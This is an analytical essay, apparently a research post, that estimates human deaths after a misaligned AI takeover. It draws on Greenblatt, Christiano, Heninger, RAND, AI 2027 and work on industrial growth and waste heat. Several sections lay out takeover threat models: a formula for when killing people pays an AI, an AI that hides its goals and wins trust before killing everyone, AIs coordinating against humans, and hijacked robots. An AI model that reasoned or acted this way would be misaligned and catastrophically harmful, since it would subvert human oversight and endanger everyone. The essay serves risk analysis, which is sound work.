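Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios leave out how people would react. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he points out that the feedback loops Kulveit and colleagues describe all make the danger worse, and none makes people push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers have already won rules on AI by striking. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled, so they may organise better than the textile workers did. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide loss of power less likely.

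The machine-breakers lost, however, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of their revolts was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI-run security forces would contain a revolution. Resistance is a good reason to doubt that a gradual takeover would succeed. If the takeover succeeds anyway, resistance makes a quiet decline less likely, because a failed uprising could cause many of the deaths to happen in the year of the revolt instead of centuries later.

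Davidson's main objection is that people could live on the income from AIs' work while their own AIs managed their investments. If AIs earn no wages, that income goes to their owners. If they do, competition among copies could push wages down to the cost of running them, or governments could take more than half in tax. Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could lose power if their AIs were aligned and told them the truth. He guesses that a world in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power in human hands or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly asked for one plausible story that ends with AIs in power and people slowly starving, rather than with shareholders or dictators in charge.

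Supporting everyone would be affordable. At $3 a day per person, 8.2 billion people would need about $9 trillion a year, which is less than a tenth of what the world produces now. If output grew tenfold and food prices stayed the same, it would be less than a hundredth. But ownership and taxes depend on a state that enforces them. A person who lives only on dividends can lose everything in one seizure, whereas a worker who loses their savings can earn more. Most people also own little capital, so billions would depend on redistribution from the start. Davidson's argument is strong against the claim that aligned AI would leave everyone powerless, but once misaligned AIs hold all the power, people's shares are worth something only if those AIs choose to honour them.

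A long decline also requires AI to stay in a state where it neither helps people nor gets rid of them. Davidson thinks that state is unstable, because millions of AIs thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people would be working on alignment for years. They would probably either solve the problem or turn out to be misaligned enough to sabotage the work. A slow decline would also give people time to see what was going wrong and correct it. A reader of *My motivation and theory of change* added that technology powerful enough to replace every human industry would probably kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose, before economic decline could.

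Economic growth makes a gradual decline over three centuries even less plausible. An economy that grew by only 3 percent a year would be about 7,000 times as large after 300 years, and its waste heat could make Earth unlivable long before then. People could dwindle for ten generations only if the AI kept food and water available and either limited its industry on Earth or moved it into space. An AI that did all this would probably have some regard for people, or some other reason to keep them alive, so it might also help them raise children if they wanted any.

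If people stopped having children because they preferred not to, it isn't clear that the AI would have harmed them. Greenblatt's definition of extinction excludes an informed decision to stop existing, but it is hard to tell such a decision from one that the AI has shaped. Jedlička expects AI to enter intimate relationships and change family life and upbringing, so some people might never look for a human partner because an artificial one is always available. Nobody would have forced them, but their choice might not be informed if the companion's makers had designed it to keep them from wanting anyone else.

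Some of the decline would happen even without a takeover, because birth rates are already low in many countries. If the world settled at 1.8 births per woman without a takeover, about 1.7 billion people would be alive in 300 years. A takeover that lowered the rate to 1.0 would leave about 5 million.

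## Whether killing people would help an AI take or keep power

An AI that gained power through the economy might never need to attack anyone, but one that had to seize power, or feared losing it, might kill people to protect itself. Whether many people die in the first weeks after a takeover therefore depends largely on whether their deaths would make the AI more secure and whether its machines could run without people.

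### What an AI would lose by killing everyone

AI runs on electricity and chips, and people supply both, so Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts argued that an AI which killed everyone in a society like today's would also destroy itself. The power grid has many parts that can break, and people make and fit the replacements. AI chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in history, with only a few key companies at each step. Engineers at these companies learn much of the necessary skill from one another on the job, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

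If an AI killed everyone, much of the electrical grid would probably stop working within days or weeks without operators and repair crews. Chips would last longer. If their ages are evenly spread and each works for six years, half of them would still work after three years. An AI with enough robots to keep the power on could therefore survive killing everyone before it knew how to make chips, but it would have only a few years to learn, with less computing power each year.

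Heninger considered several ways around the problem. A superintelligence might work out how to do everything by itself, but it couldn't be sure without trying, and an AI with long-term goals would be risking its whole future on untested skills. If it practised first, people would be more likely to notice, because it would be harder to hide a chip factory than to hide its goals. It could persuade or force skilled workers to keep working for it, but it would need the cooperation of people all over the world. An AI without long-term goals might not mind dying, but it would also have less reason to seize power.

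A reader objected that Heninger hadn't considered how an AI would try to solve these problems, and so had missed obvious ways to reduce them. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time and thought the interesting question was how long.

Secrecy also matters less if people want to automate the economy anyway. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described the catastrophe he considers most likely, in which AIs are already designing and running factories, warehouses and data centres, and operating robots, before anything goes wrong. By then, people would have done much of the work of making themselves unnecessary.

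Alexey Turchin, a writer on threats to human survival, argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI needs self-sufficient machines only if it wants to rule a world without people. Without robots, it could still kill everyone and itself, or rule the world by forcing people to work. Turchin expects the machines to include humanoid robots, mostly to operate equipment built for humans, and thinks the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the world economy. He guesses that building it might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. The AI would be most vulnerable to attack during that time because, unlike people, it needs a constant supply of electricity.

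An AI that needs workers has a reason to spare those workers, but not necessarily anyone else. Suppose it needs 100 million people to run its mines, power plants and factories, and each of them depends on four others for food, medical care and other necessities. It would have a reason to keep 500 million people alive, about 6 percent of humanity. The number might be much higher, because killing the other 94 percent could wreck the economy that supports the workers. The AI's need for workers is therefore a strong reason to doubt that everyone would die on the first day, but a weaker reason to doubt that billions would die.

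### What robots can do

Robots can already do some factory work. Carmakers have tested humanoid robots on simple jobs such as handling parts, and language models can plan the steps of a robot's task.

Maintaining a power grid takes much longer chains of steps. If a robot got each step right 96 percent of the time, it would complete a 50-step repair without a mistake only 13 percent of the time. If it noticed every mistake and retried that step once, it would finish 92 percent of the time. A robot packing car parts can usually pick up a part it has dropped, but one working on a high-voltage line might not be able to retry after a mistake.

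An AI would also need a very large number of robots, though it might not have to build them all itself. RAND has warned policymakers that millions of robots already in use could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. The more robots people buy for their own purposes, the sooner an AI could do without human workers.

### When killing people would pay

People could threaten an AI in power by attacking its data centres, sabotaging its electricity supply or building a rival AI. Killing them would remove the threat, but a failed attempt could turn people who would have tolerated the AI into enemies.

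This trade-off can be written as a simple formula. Let S be the AI's chance of ending up securely in power if it spares people, and K its chance if it kills most of them. By sparing people, it gives up a share of its expected winnings equal to:

(K − S) ÷ K

An indifferent AI kills people whenever K is greater than S. An AI that cares about people spares them if it is willing to give up more than that share. The percentages below are invented, except that the third row uses Christiano's guess about a very powerful AI.

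| Situation | S | K | Share the AI must be willing to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak AI that can't guard people | 50% | 60% | 17% |
| A stronger AI that can guard most people | 99% | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| An AI far stronger than humanity | Almost 100% | Higher by less than 1 in a billion | Less than a billionth |
| A weak AI whose attack would unite people against it | 50% | 40% | Nothing |

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could make people harmless with less than a trillionth of its resources. A weak AI might find it hard to be sure that people weren't a threat unless it killed them. It might also threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats. So an AI that cares enough about people to stop its industry from killing them may still kill them during the takeover.

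Carl Shulman's alternative, an AI guard for every person, would be harder to power soon after a takeover. If each guard used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, they would need 820 gigawatts in total. That would be a tiny share of the power available to an AI with industry across the solar system, but it is more than a fifth of the electricity the world generates today. If each guard ran on one of today's leading AI chips, which draw about a kilowatt, the guards would need more than twice the world's electricity supply.

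Shulman was describing a mature AI society, where such guards would be common. An AI that had just taken power wouldn't have them, though it also wouldn't need to watch small children or remote farmers closely. Taking away people's weapons and advanced chips would remove much of the danger and use far less energy than the guards would.

Greenblatt doubts that killing people early would help even a fairly weak AI. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he argued that mass killing adds risk because people can respond, while an AI that waits can gradually build up control. The AI may also need human allies for a time. He also wondered whether killing 90 percent of people would improve an AI's odds much more than killing 30 percent.

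One commenter saw a tension in this, because an AI could safely ignore people only if it suddenly became vastly stronger than them, and Greenblatt is among those who find such a jump least plausible. If AI improves gradually, the first AI able to win might be only slightly stronger than humanity and would have to worry about a counterattack. Greenblatt replied that the AI could also use that time to entrench itself. Gradual progress therefore leads to fewer deaths only if the AI can safely wait. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month might attack while it is still weak.

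A weak AI has the most to gain from killing people, but it is also the most likely to need human workers, so it might kill many people and force the rest to work. The risk of early extinction is highest when an AI's machines can run without people but guarding people still takes a lot of resources. That period might be short, because factories that can build robots without human help could presumably soon build robot guards too.

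### An AI that waits

AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells the story of an AI patient enough to delay the killing for years. The scenario has two endings. In the one where the United States and China keep racing each other to build better AI, everyone dies. These are the story's fictional dates:

| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
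| November 2027 | The American company OpenBrain starts using Agent-5, a misaligned superintelligence |
| December 2027 | People have their last plausible chance to keep control of their future |
| End of 2028 | AI-run industrial zones make a million robots a month |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs arrange for a joint successor, Consensus-1, to replace them |
| Early 2030 | The robot economy has filled its zones and much of the ocean, and starts spreading into areas where people live |
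| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills most people within hours, and drones kill the few survivors |

In the scenario AI 2027, Agent-5 could attempt an open coup in December 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so it works through politics instead, giving excellent advice and trading favours. The economy booms, and governments pay generous incomes to people who have lost their jobs. By 2029, everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but people trust the AIs more with each week that passes without an attack.

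Consensus-1 kills people about two and a half years after they lose control. Greenblatt noted that by then, killing them makes almost no difference to the AI's hold on power, and that killing large numbers of people earlier would have added risk without helping. Consensus-1 builds around people for about three months, then kills them because they are too much in its way.

These deaths result from industrial expansion, even though the AI causes them on purpose. The death toll stays at zero for two and a half years and then jumps to 100 percent of people. An AI that cared even slightly about people could have moved them into shelters, because it no longer had any reason to fear them. The story is therefore better evidence that sharing a planet with an indifferent AI is dangerous than that an AI must kill people to take or keep power.

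### Wars between AIs

An AI with rivals would find it harder to be patient, which is why Christiano considers war between AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. An AI at war might seize resources that people need, or be unable to spare even a few days to keep them safe.

How much a few days matter depends on how fast the AIs grow. Suppose two equally strong AIs are at war, each doubling its industry every month, and one pauses its growth for two days to move people to safety. Its share of their combined industry falls from 50 percent to about 49 percent. If they instead double every day, its share falls to 20 percent. An AI might accept the smaller loss unless the war was very close, but the larger one could mean defeat.

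More AIs also make it more likely that at least one would gain from mass death, as Greenblatt pointed out. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of gaining from it, the chance that at least one would is 40 percent with ten AIs and 64 percent with twenty. A commenter on his *Notes* added that competition makes risky plans more attractive. An AI that expects a rival to strike first can't spend years winning people's trust.

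AIs would have a strong reason to make a deal rather than fight, because war destroys things both sides want. Humans often fail to make such deals when the balance of power is changing quickly or when they can't check whether the other side is keeping its promises. Rapid industrial growth would make it hard for AIs to find terms that both sides would keep accepting, but AIs might be better than humans at checking compliance.

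In AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs avoid war by designing a new AI, Consensus-1, to serve both their interests. They then replace their software with it while each side monitors the other. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own machines that already run Consensus-1, along with all of the other side's machines.

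Such a deal could prevent a war without protecting people. AIs could also cooperate against people while fighting each other. A commenter on Soares's post thought there might well be several competing groups of AIs, but expected them to coordinate to take power from humans. The commenter compared them to the colonial powers, which constantly fought each other while conquering other peoples.

The Second World War killed about 3 percent of the world's population in six years, and most of the dead were civilians. A war between AIs could kill a much larger share of humanity, even if people were only bystanders, because neither side would need to protect a population of its own.

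### Coups and conquests

Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about 25 percent of people on average, if industry doesn't cause extinction. He bases this partly on the history of coups, which usually kill only a small share of a country's people, and he thinks that avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for the plotters. Several readers objected that coup leaders limit the killing because they want a population to rule, while an AI would have no use for one.

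Greenblatt answered that rulers who live on mineral wealth also need very few citizens. A critic replied that these rulers still have to sell the minerals, and that mass murder leads to sanctions. An AI with its own mines and factories wouldn't need customers. Greenblatt conceded that indiscriminate killing might help an AI more than it helps human plotters, but he still thought the lesson from coups applied to AI.

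Foreign conquest may be a better comparison, because conquerors come from outside the society they take over. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works to raise awareness of these dangers, used the Netherlands as an example in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. In 1940, German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 percent of the country's 9 million people, and the Netherlands surrendered. The nonprofit argued that an AI could likewise take control without killing many people, and then cause extinction over any period it liked.

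During the occupation of the Netherlands that followed, the Germans murdered about 100,000 Dutch Jews, almost ninety times as many people as the bombing had killed. A low death toll during a conquest therefore does not guarantee safety afterwards. The conquerors were hostile to their victims, though, so the example is weak evidence of how an indifferent AI would behave.

The conquest of the Americas killed a far larger share of people, but over a much longer time. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 60 million people lived there in 1492, and that the population had fallen by around 90 percent by 1600. It shrank by about 2 percent a year on average, halving every 33 years. Diseases from Europe caused most of the deaths, along with war, forced labour and famine. In Mexico, the Aztec capital fell in 1521, but two of the worst epidemics came in 1545 and 1576, so many of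 the deaths came decades after the takeover.

This history complicates both sides of the argument about coups. The Spanish defeated the Aztecs with the help of many thousands of native allies, which fits Greenblatt's point that a conqueror may need people. The Spanish also wanted native workers, but that didn't prevent the population from collapsing, and colonists brought in enslaved Africans to replace those who had died. An AI wouldn't carry diseases by accident, but pollution from its industry could also kill people unintentionally.

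In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff made rough forecasts from a much wider range of comparisons. One was the arrival of a species much more intelligent than the others, such as humans. The share of other species that went extinct as a result ranges from 0 to 67 percent depending on the measure, with a weighted average of about 7 percent. He also looked at governments and companies, earlier inventions, faulty products and other possible causes of human extinction.

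Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the comparisons, with averages from about 0.03 to 4 percent. His estimates of AI's expected control over the resources people now hold were much higher, with averages from about 16 to 26 percent. If those shares are treated as the chance of a takeover, between about 0.1 and 25 percent of takeovers would lead to extinction by 2070. This conversion is crude, because an AI could control a quarter of the world's resources without having taken over. Freitas-Groff called the work rough and full of judgement calls.

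His comparisons suggest that gaining control is much more common than causing extinction. They are weaker evidence of how many individuals die, because a species counts as surviving even if it loses most of its members. The peoples of the Americas survived even though their numbers fell by 90 percent.

### Whether an AI could kill everyone

A RAND team studied whether an AI that wanted to cause human extinction could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, summarised its 2025 report in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

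The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because people are too numerous and widely spread. It considered a pandemic a plausible cause of extinction, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move to cooler places, even the poles. A deliberate release of much stronger greenhouse gases could leave nowhere on Earth to live.

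According to Vermeer, none of these extinctions could happen by accident. The AI would need to have extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it, and hide its actions for long enough. It would also need to keep operating without human support after society began to collapse, because killing the last survivors would take further work. The team thought an AI that failed to meet even one of these requirements would not succeed, but that people could plausibly create one that met them all, perhaps unintentionally.

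Most of these obstacles would be much smaller after a takeover. An AI with effectively all power would already control the physical systems, and it would have little need to hide or to persuade anyone. It might still need people, depending on what its robots could do. RAND's findings are therefore more reassuring about an AI that tries to exterminate humanity before taking power than about one that already has power.

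The Existential Risk Observatory also objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three dangers. A reader replied that the Observatory should have offered a concrete alternative. Neither RAND's scenarios nor the lack of other examples can show what a much more intelligent AI might invent.

RAND's focus on extinction also leaves out most of what matters for a death toll. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that an AI could still cause considerable devastation if people gave it that goal, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Such a disease would kill over eight billion people without meeting RAND's standard for extinction.

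An AI that killed only to protect its power could stop once the survivors were too few to threaten it. Hunting down the last isolated groups would take effort and gain it almost nothing, unless it wanted them dead for another reason or needed their land.

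## How fast industrial growth would make Earth unlivable

An AI that left the last survivors alone could still kill them by expanding its industry. Mines, factories and computers turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. They also take up land, and enough solar collectors in space would block the Sun. When people began to die would depend mostly on how quickly the AI's industry doubled and how much of it stayed on Earth.

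### How much heat Earth can shed

A planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so its temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it has to shed. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and has an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin, or 15°C. If industry adds heat equal to a share x of that sunlight, the surface eventually warms by:

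288 × ((1 + x)^¼ − 1)

Extra heat equal to 1 percent of absorbed sunlight causes about 0.7°C of warming, or 0.6°C if calculated from 255 kelvin, the temperature at which Earth as a whole radiates to space. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, roughly a six-thousandth of the absorbed sunlight, so waste heat causes little warming yet. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put it at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. But six doublings of energy use would bring waste heat to 1 percent of absorbed sunlight, and four more would bring it to 18 percent.

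| Extra heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming | Doublings from today | Doubling every month | Doubling every year | Doubling every 23 years (3% growth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7°C | 6 | 6 months | 6 years | 140 years |
| 9% | 6°C | 9 | 9 months | 9 years | 210 years |
| 18% | 12°C | 10 | 10 months | 10 years | 240 years |
| 72% | 42°C | 12 | 12 months | 12 years | 280 years |
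| 100% | 54°C | 12.5 | 12.5 months | 12.5 years | 290 years |

The 6, 12 and 42°C rows are thresholds that Balbi and Lingam took from earlier research. Rapid warming of about 6°C might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide. At 12°C, heat stress could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals, including people. Sweating can't cool a person once a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth stays above about 35°C, and in those conditions even a healthy adult resting in the shade dies within hours. At 42°C of warming, so much water vapour rises into the upper atmosphere that the planet starts to lose its water to space.

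Balbi and Lingam found that if any technological civilisation on an Earth-like planet increases its energy use by about 1 percent a year, the planet becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of that growth. The table's method gives a similar answer of about 840 years for 12 doublings from today's level at the same growth rate. Efficiency doesn't help much, because an industry that needed only a tenth of the energy could double only 3.3 more times.

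The formula probably underestimates the warming, because it leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour. Balbi and Lingam used it to predict how much waste heat would warm the United States and western Europe by 2100, and got 0.36°C, while detailed climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54°C. The formula fails completely if the planet enters a runaway greenhouse. A hot, wet atmosphere can radiate only about 280 to 300 watts per square metre, however hot the ground gets. Earth now absorbs about 240, so waste heat equal to 20 percent of that would bring the planet to the limit. Industry would produce that much after about ten doublings. Past the limit, the surface would keep heating until the oceans had evaporated.

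The sea would delay the warming, though, which matters if industry grows very fast. If the top 70 metres of the ocean have to warm along with the air, Earth would reach 12°C of warming after about 11 years instead of 10 with yearly doublings, and after about 14 months instead of 10 with monthly doublings. Land heats up faster than the sea, and people living near the factories would feel the heat first. Waste heat already noticeably warms some large industrial cities.

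### Boiling the oceans

Greenblatt and Levin both use boiling oceans as an image of what unchecked industry would do. Literally boiling the oceans away would take about 4 × 10²⁷ joules. The oceans hold about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water, and each kilogram takes 0.4 million joules to heat from 4°C to boiling point and another 2.3 million to turn into steam. Industry that gave off as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun would take about a thousand years to supply that much energy, even if none of the heat escaped into space.

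If industry kept doubling every year beyond that point, it could supply the energy in about ten more years. But after the first four of those doublings, the formula gives a surface temperature above 300°C, which would ruin ordinary electronics. An AI with factories on Earth would therefore have reason to stop growing there, or to leave, long before it boiled the sea.

Heat or hunger would kill people well before the oceans boiled. This changes one detail of Levin's argument that people would resist desperately when they saw the oceans about to boil. Their warning would instead be failed harvests and lethal summers. If industry doubled every year, this warning would come only a few years before most of the planet became too hot to live on. After six years of such growth, industry would have warmed Earth less than burning fossil fuels already has.

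### How fast robots could build more robots

The gap between centuries and months in the table comes entirely from differences in doubling time. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, but people still do most of the work of making robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note its publisher describes as rough, tries to work out what would happen if robots could do all of it.

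One of its estimates starts from American factories. Each year they produce goods worth about half as much as their physical capital, so they could double in about two years if all their output were more factories and machines. Running them day and night under better management would shorten that to a year or less. The other estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of manual work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories in a hurry is expensive, which raises the doubling time to one or two years, but free AI labour lowers it to about one year.

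Forethought expects growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings would take between 2 and 7.5 years. Forethought uses biology to estimate an upper limit on speed. In good conditions, rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so machines might eventually double as quickly.

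Damon Binder, a researcher with a doctorate in physics, made more detailed estimates in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), using government tables that record what 398 sectors of the American economy buy from one another. Binder added the equipment each sector needs, assumed robots and computers replaced workers, and calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. With today's production methods and everything reinvested, it would double every 9 to 14 months. If people kept consuming part of the output, each doubling could take 1.2 to 2.2 years. After a takeover the AI would decide how much people consumed, so the faster figures may be the relevant ones.

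Later parts of the series no longer assume today's methods. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* estimates that cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other changes would cut the doubling time to four to eight months. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* looks only at energy, which is the tightest limit on growth with current technology. It considers solar panels made of thin plastic film, which robots would roll out across the ground and replace after a year. The number of panels could double every ten days to a month, accounting for the factories needed to make them.

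| Estimate | Doubling time | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, first robot factories | About a year | 10 years, or 2 to 7.5 if growth speeds up |
| Binder, today's methods | 9 to 14 months | 7.5 to 12 years |
| Binder, faster methods | 4 to 8 months | 3 to 7 years |
| Binder, solar power alone | 10 days to a month | 3 to 10 months |

The last row is a limit for solar panels only. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could take longer to multiply because they depend on longer supply chains. These figures are hard to reconcile with the factories in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, which may double every hour. Some algae double in a couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity or move energy over long distances. Solar panels finished at sunset also produce no electricity until morning.

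### What could slow the growth

Many of the usual objections to explosive growth would be weaker after an AI takeover. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It finds that most probably wouldn't be decisive, but that nobody should yet be highly confident of explosive growth. An AI that already held all the power would face no regulators and need no customers. One reader of Binder's first part asked who would be buying a car every other day. Another replied with the example of an alien planet covered in automated factories, which can double every month whether or not the planet's unimportant native animals want their products.

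Physical limits would remain. Binder calculated that expanding the economy's capital fourfold would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Expanding it tenfold would bring copper mines close to ore so poor that extracting the metal might take a hundred times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment, and electricity could replace oil. But a tenfold expansion is only a little over three doublings. Reaching lethal heat would take about ten, which would make the economy a thousand times as large as today's, far outside anything the American tables describe.

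Chips might also hold growth back. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* thought it plausible that chip-making, with its long lead times, would become the bottleneck by the fourth doubling if it wasn't one from the start. Binder doubted this because chips are a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, but admitted to not having studied it in detail. On LessWrong's copy of *The industrial explosion*, another commenter argued that the fastest doublings were too optimistic for solar-powered factories, because panels must first generate as much energy as it took to make them. The fourth part of Binder's series calculates how long that takes, and gets short times only by using very flimsy panels.

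Binder estimates that the economy would also need several years to convert before it could grow at the maximum rate, because it now has too many services and too few mines and machine shops. An AI that started with only a hundredth of the world's industry would need almost seven extra doublings to produce the same amount of heat. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, sharing Moorhouse's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

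That seems right for a world still run by people, who might not want their economy to double every year. It applies less to an ambitious AI with nobody to stop it. If the AI grew its economy as fast as it could, I would expect ten doublings to take between 3 and 15 years, including the conversion. Greenblatt's scenario, in which most deaths happen within a few years, fits only the fast end of that range, unless something other than heat kills people first.

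### Losing the land first

Most of the available sources of heat would harm people in some other way before they overheated the planet. Burning fossil fuels fast enough for their heat to warm Earth by 12°C would use up all the known reserves in about three weeks, although the carbon dioxide would go on heating Earth for centuries.

Solar panels on the ground cause much less warming than a power station with the same output, because the Sun's energy would reach Earth anyway. Panels add heat mainly by being darker than what they cover. Panels that covered all the land and reflected nothing would warm Earth by roughly 9°C, according to Balbi and Lingam's formula.

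By then there would be no land left to farm. Binder's thin-film panels would cover all the land on Earth when they produced 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, which is about 300 times as much power as people use today, or a little over eight doublings. Two doublings earlier, they would cover only a quarter of the land, much of which could be desert. If output doubled every year, they would cover the rest within two years. Floating panels on the sea as well would allow fewer than two more doublings, so people would lose their fields a year or two later.

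An AI could reach the lethal temperatures in the heat table only with a vast supply of nuclear power or extra sunlight sent down from space. Binder considers fusion speculative and expects large fission plants to be slow to build. With either energy source, an AI could make the planet too hot for crops even if it left farmland alone. If industry doubles every year, famine from heat and famine from lost farmland would come within a few years of each other, so being wrong about the energy source changes the date less than being wrong about the doubling time.

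### When the Sun would go dark

An AI that wanted far more power than Earth receives could build a Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates how long this might take. The paper is about how easily a civilisation could spread to other galaxies, using a swarm to power the launches, rather than about AI takeover.

In this design, machines take Mercury apart and turn half of it into solar collectors. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. They use a tenth of the power to launch material into space, and each batch takes five years to become working collectors in the right orbit. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

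A swarm that starts as one square kilometre of panels must double about 55 times to surround the Sun, and each doubling takes seven months on average. If the share of sunlight that the swarm blocks grows at the same pace, people on Earth notice almost nothing for 27 years. Four years before the swarm blocks all sunlight, they have lost 1 percent of it. Two years later they have lost 10 percent, and they lose the rest over the final two years.

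A 10 percent loss of sunlight would eventually make Earth about 7.5°C colder, a bigger drop than in the last ice age. However, complete darkness might not freeze the planet. The swarm's machines would turn the sunlight they used into waste heat and radiate it in all directions as infrared. If they stayed near the Sun, Earth could receive nearly as much energy as it does now. Plants can't grow in infrared light, so harvests would fail whether or not the ground froze.

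The essay *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* challenges the 31-year date because the last stage of the plan directs a large part of the Sun's power at one small planet. If all of that power turned into heat, Mercury would reach 97,000 kelvin, while the most heat-resistant material melts at around 4,000. The mining equipment would reach its heat limit after about two decades, and the rest would take decades or even millennia longer.

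The essay also suggests ways round this, such as mining cold asteroids or making lighter collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg budgeted for collectors of iron half a millimetre thick, but thought the most likely design was a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over struts. The film alone would use about a five-hundredth as much metal, and removing so little of the planet would take less than a hundredth of the energy. The equipment might still reach its heat limit, but the resulting delay would be far shorter.

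The other uncertain assumption is that each batch takes five years. If an AI's factories could process a batch in six months, and everything else stayed the same, the swarm would take only about five or six years. The AI would still have to get its first machines to Mercury, and to steer a huge number of collectors for as long as it wanted the power. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) also concludes that a swarm made from Mercury could be ready within decades, but that a chain of collisions might make a large one impossible to maintain for long periods.

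### The size of the gap

To keep Earth lit, the AI would have to leave a gap in the swarm. Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ would be the right fraction of the swarm to leave open if the Sun were a single point. At Mercury's distance, that gap would be about 2,500 kilometres in radius.

But the Sun is a disc 109 times as wide as Earth. Somebody looking up through a hole of that size would see only about a thirty-thousandth of it, and noon would be roughly 13 times as bright as a full moon. To show every part of Earth the whole Sun, the hole must be wide enough for a ray from any edge of the Sun to reach any edge of Earth. Its radius is:

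Sun's radius × (1 − r/d) + Earth's radius × r/d

Here r is the swarm's distance from the Sun and d is Earth's. For a swarm at Mercury's average distance, r/d is 0.387, so the hole has a radius of about 430,000 kilometres. It takes up 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm's area, about 30,000 times the fraction for a point-like Sun.

| What the AI leaves open | Share of the Sun's light that passes through |
|---|---|
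| Only the light that lands on Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A hole that follows Earth round its orbit | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A permanent clear band in the plane of Earth's orbit | 0.7% |

The moving hole is harder to manage than the band, because the collectors circle the Sun faster than Earth does. Each one would have to turn edge-on or move aside whenever it passed between Earth and the Sun. Most of the light that went through the hole would miss Earth, and the AI could catch it with more collectors farther out. Enough of them would bring its loss back towards 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Yudkowsky's number is therefore the least an AI could give up. A hole without the extra collectors would lose much more light, though still very little for an AI that expected to own billions of galaxies.

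An AI could avoid blocking Earth's sunlight by putting the whole swarm of solar collectors beyond Earth's orbit. At twice Earth's distance from the Sun, the collectors would have to cover about 27 times as much area as at Mercury's distance, and the heat they gave off inwards would warm Earth. A swarm close to the Sun would take fewer resources to build, so an AI that gave no thought to people would probably build it there and block Earth's sunlight.

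### If the industry leaves Earth

An AI might move to space early even if it didn't care about people, because its own machines work worse on a hot planet. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) reports that a solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. Cooling is easier than critics often suppose, and radiators would make up only 2 to 5 percent of an orbiting data centre's total cost. People also couldn't walk in and unplug the machines. Over the long run, computing could grow a billion times larger in space than it could on Earth.

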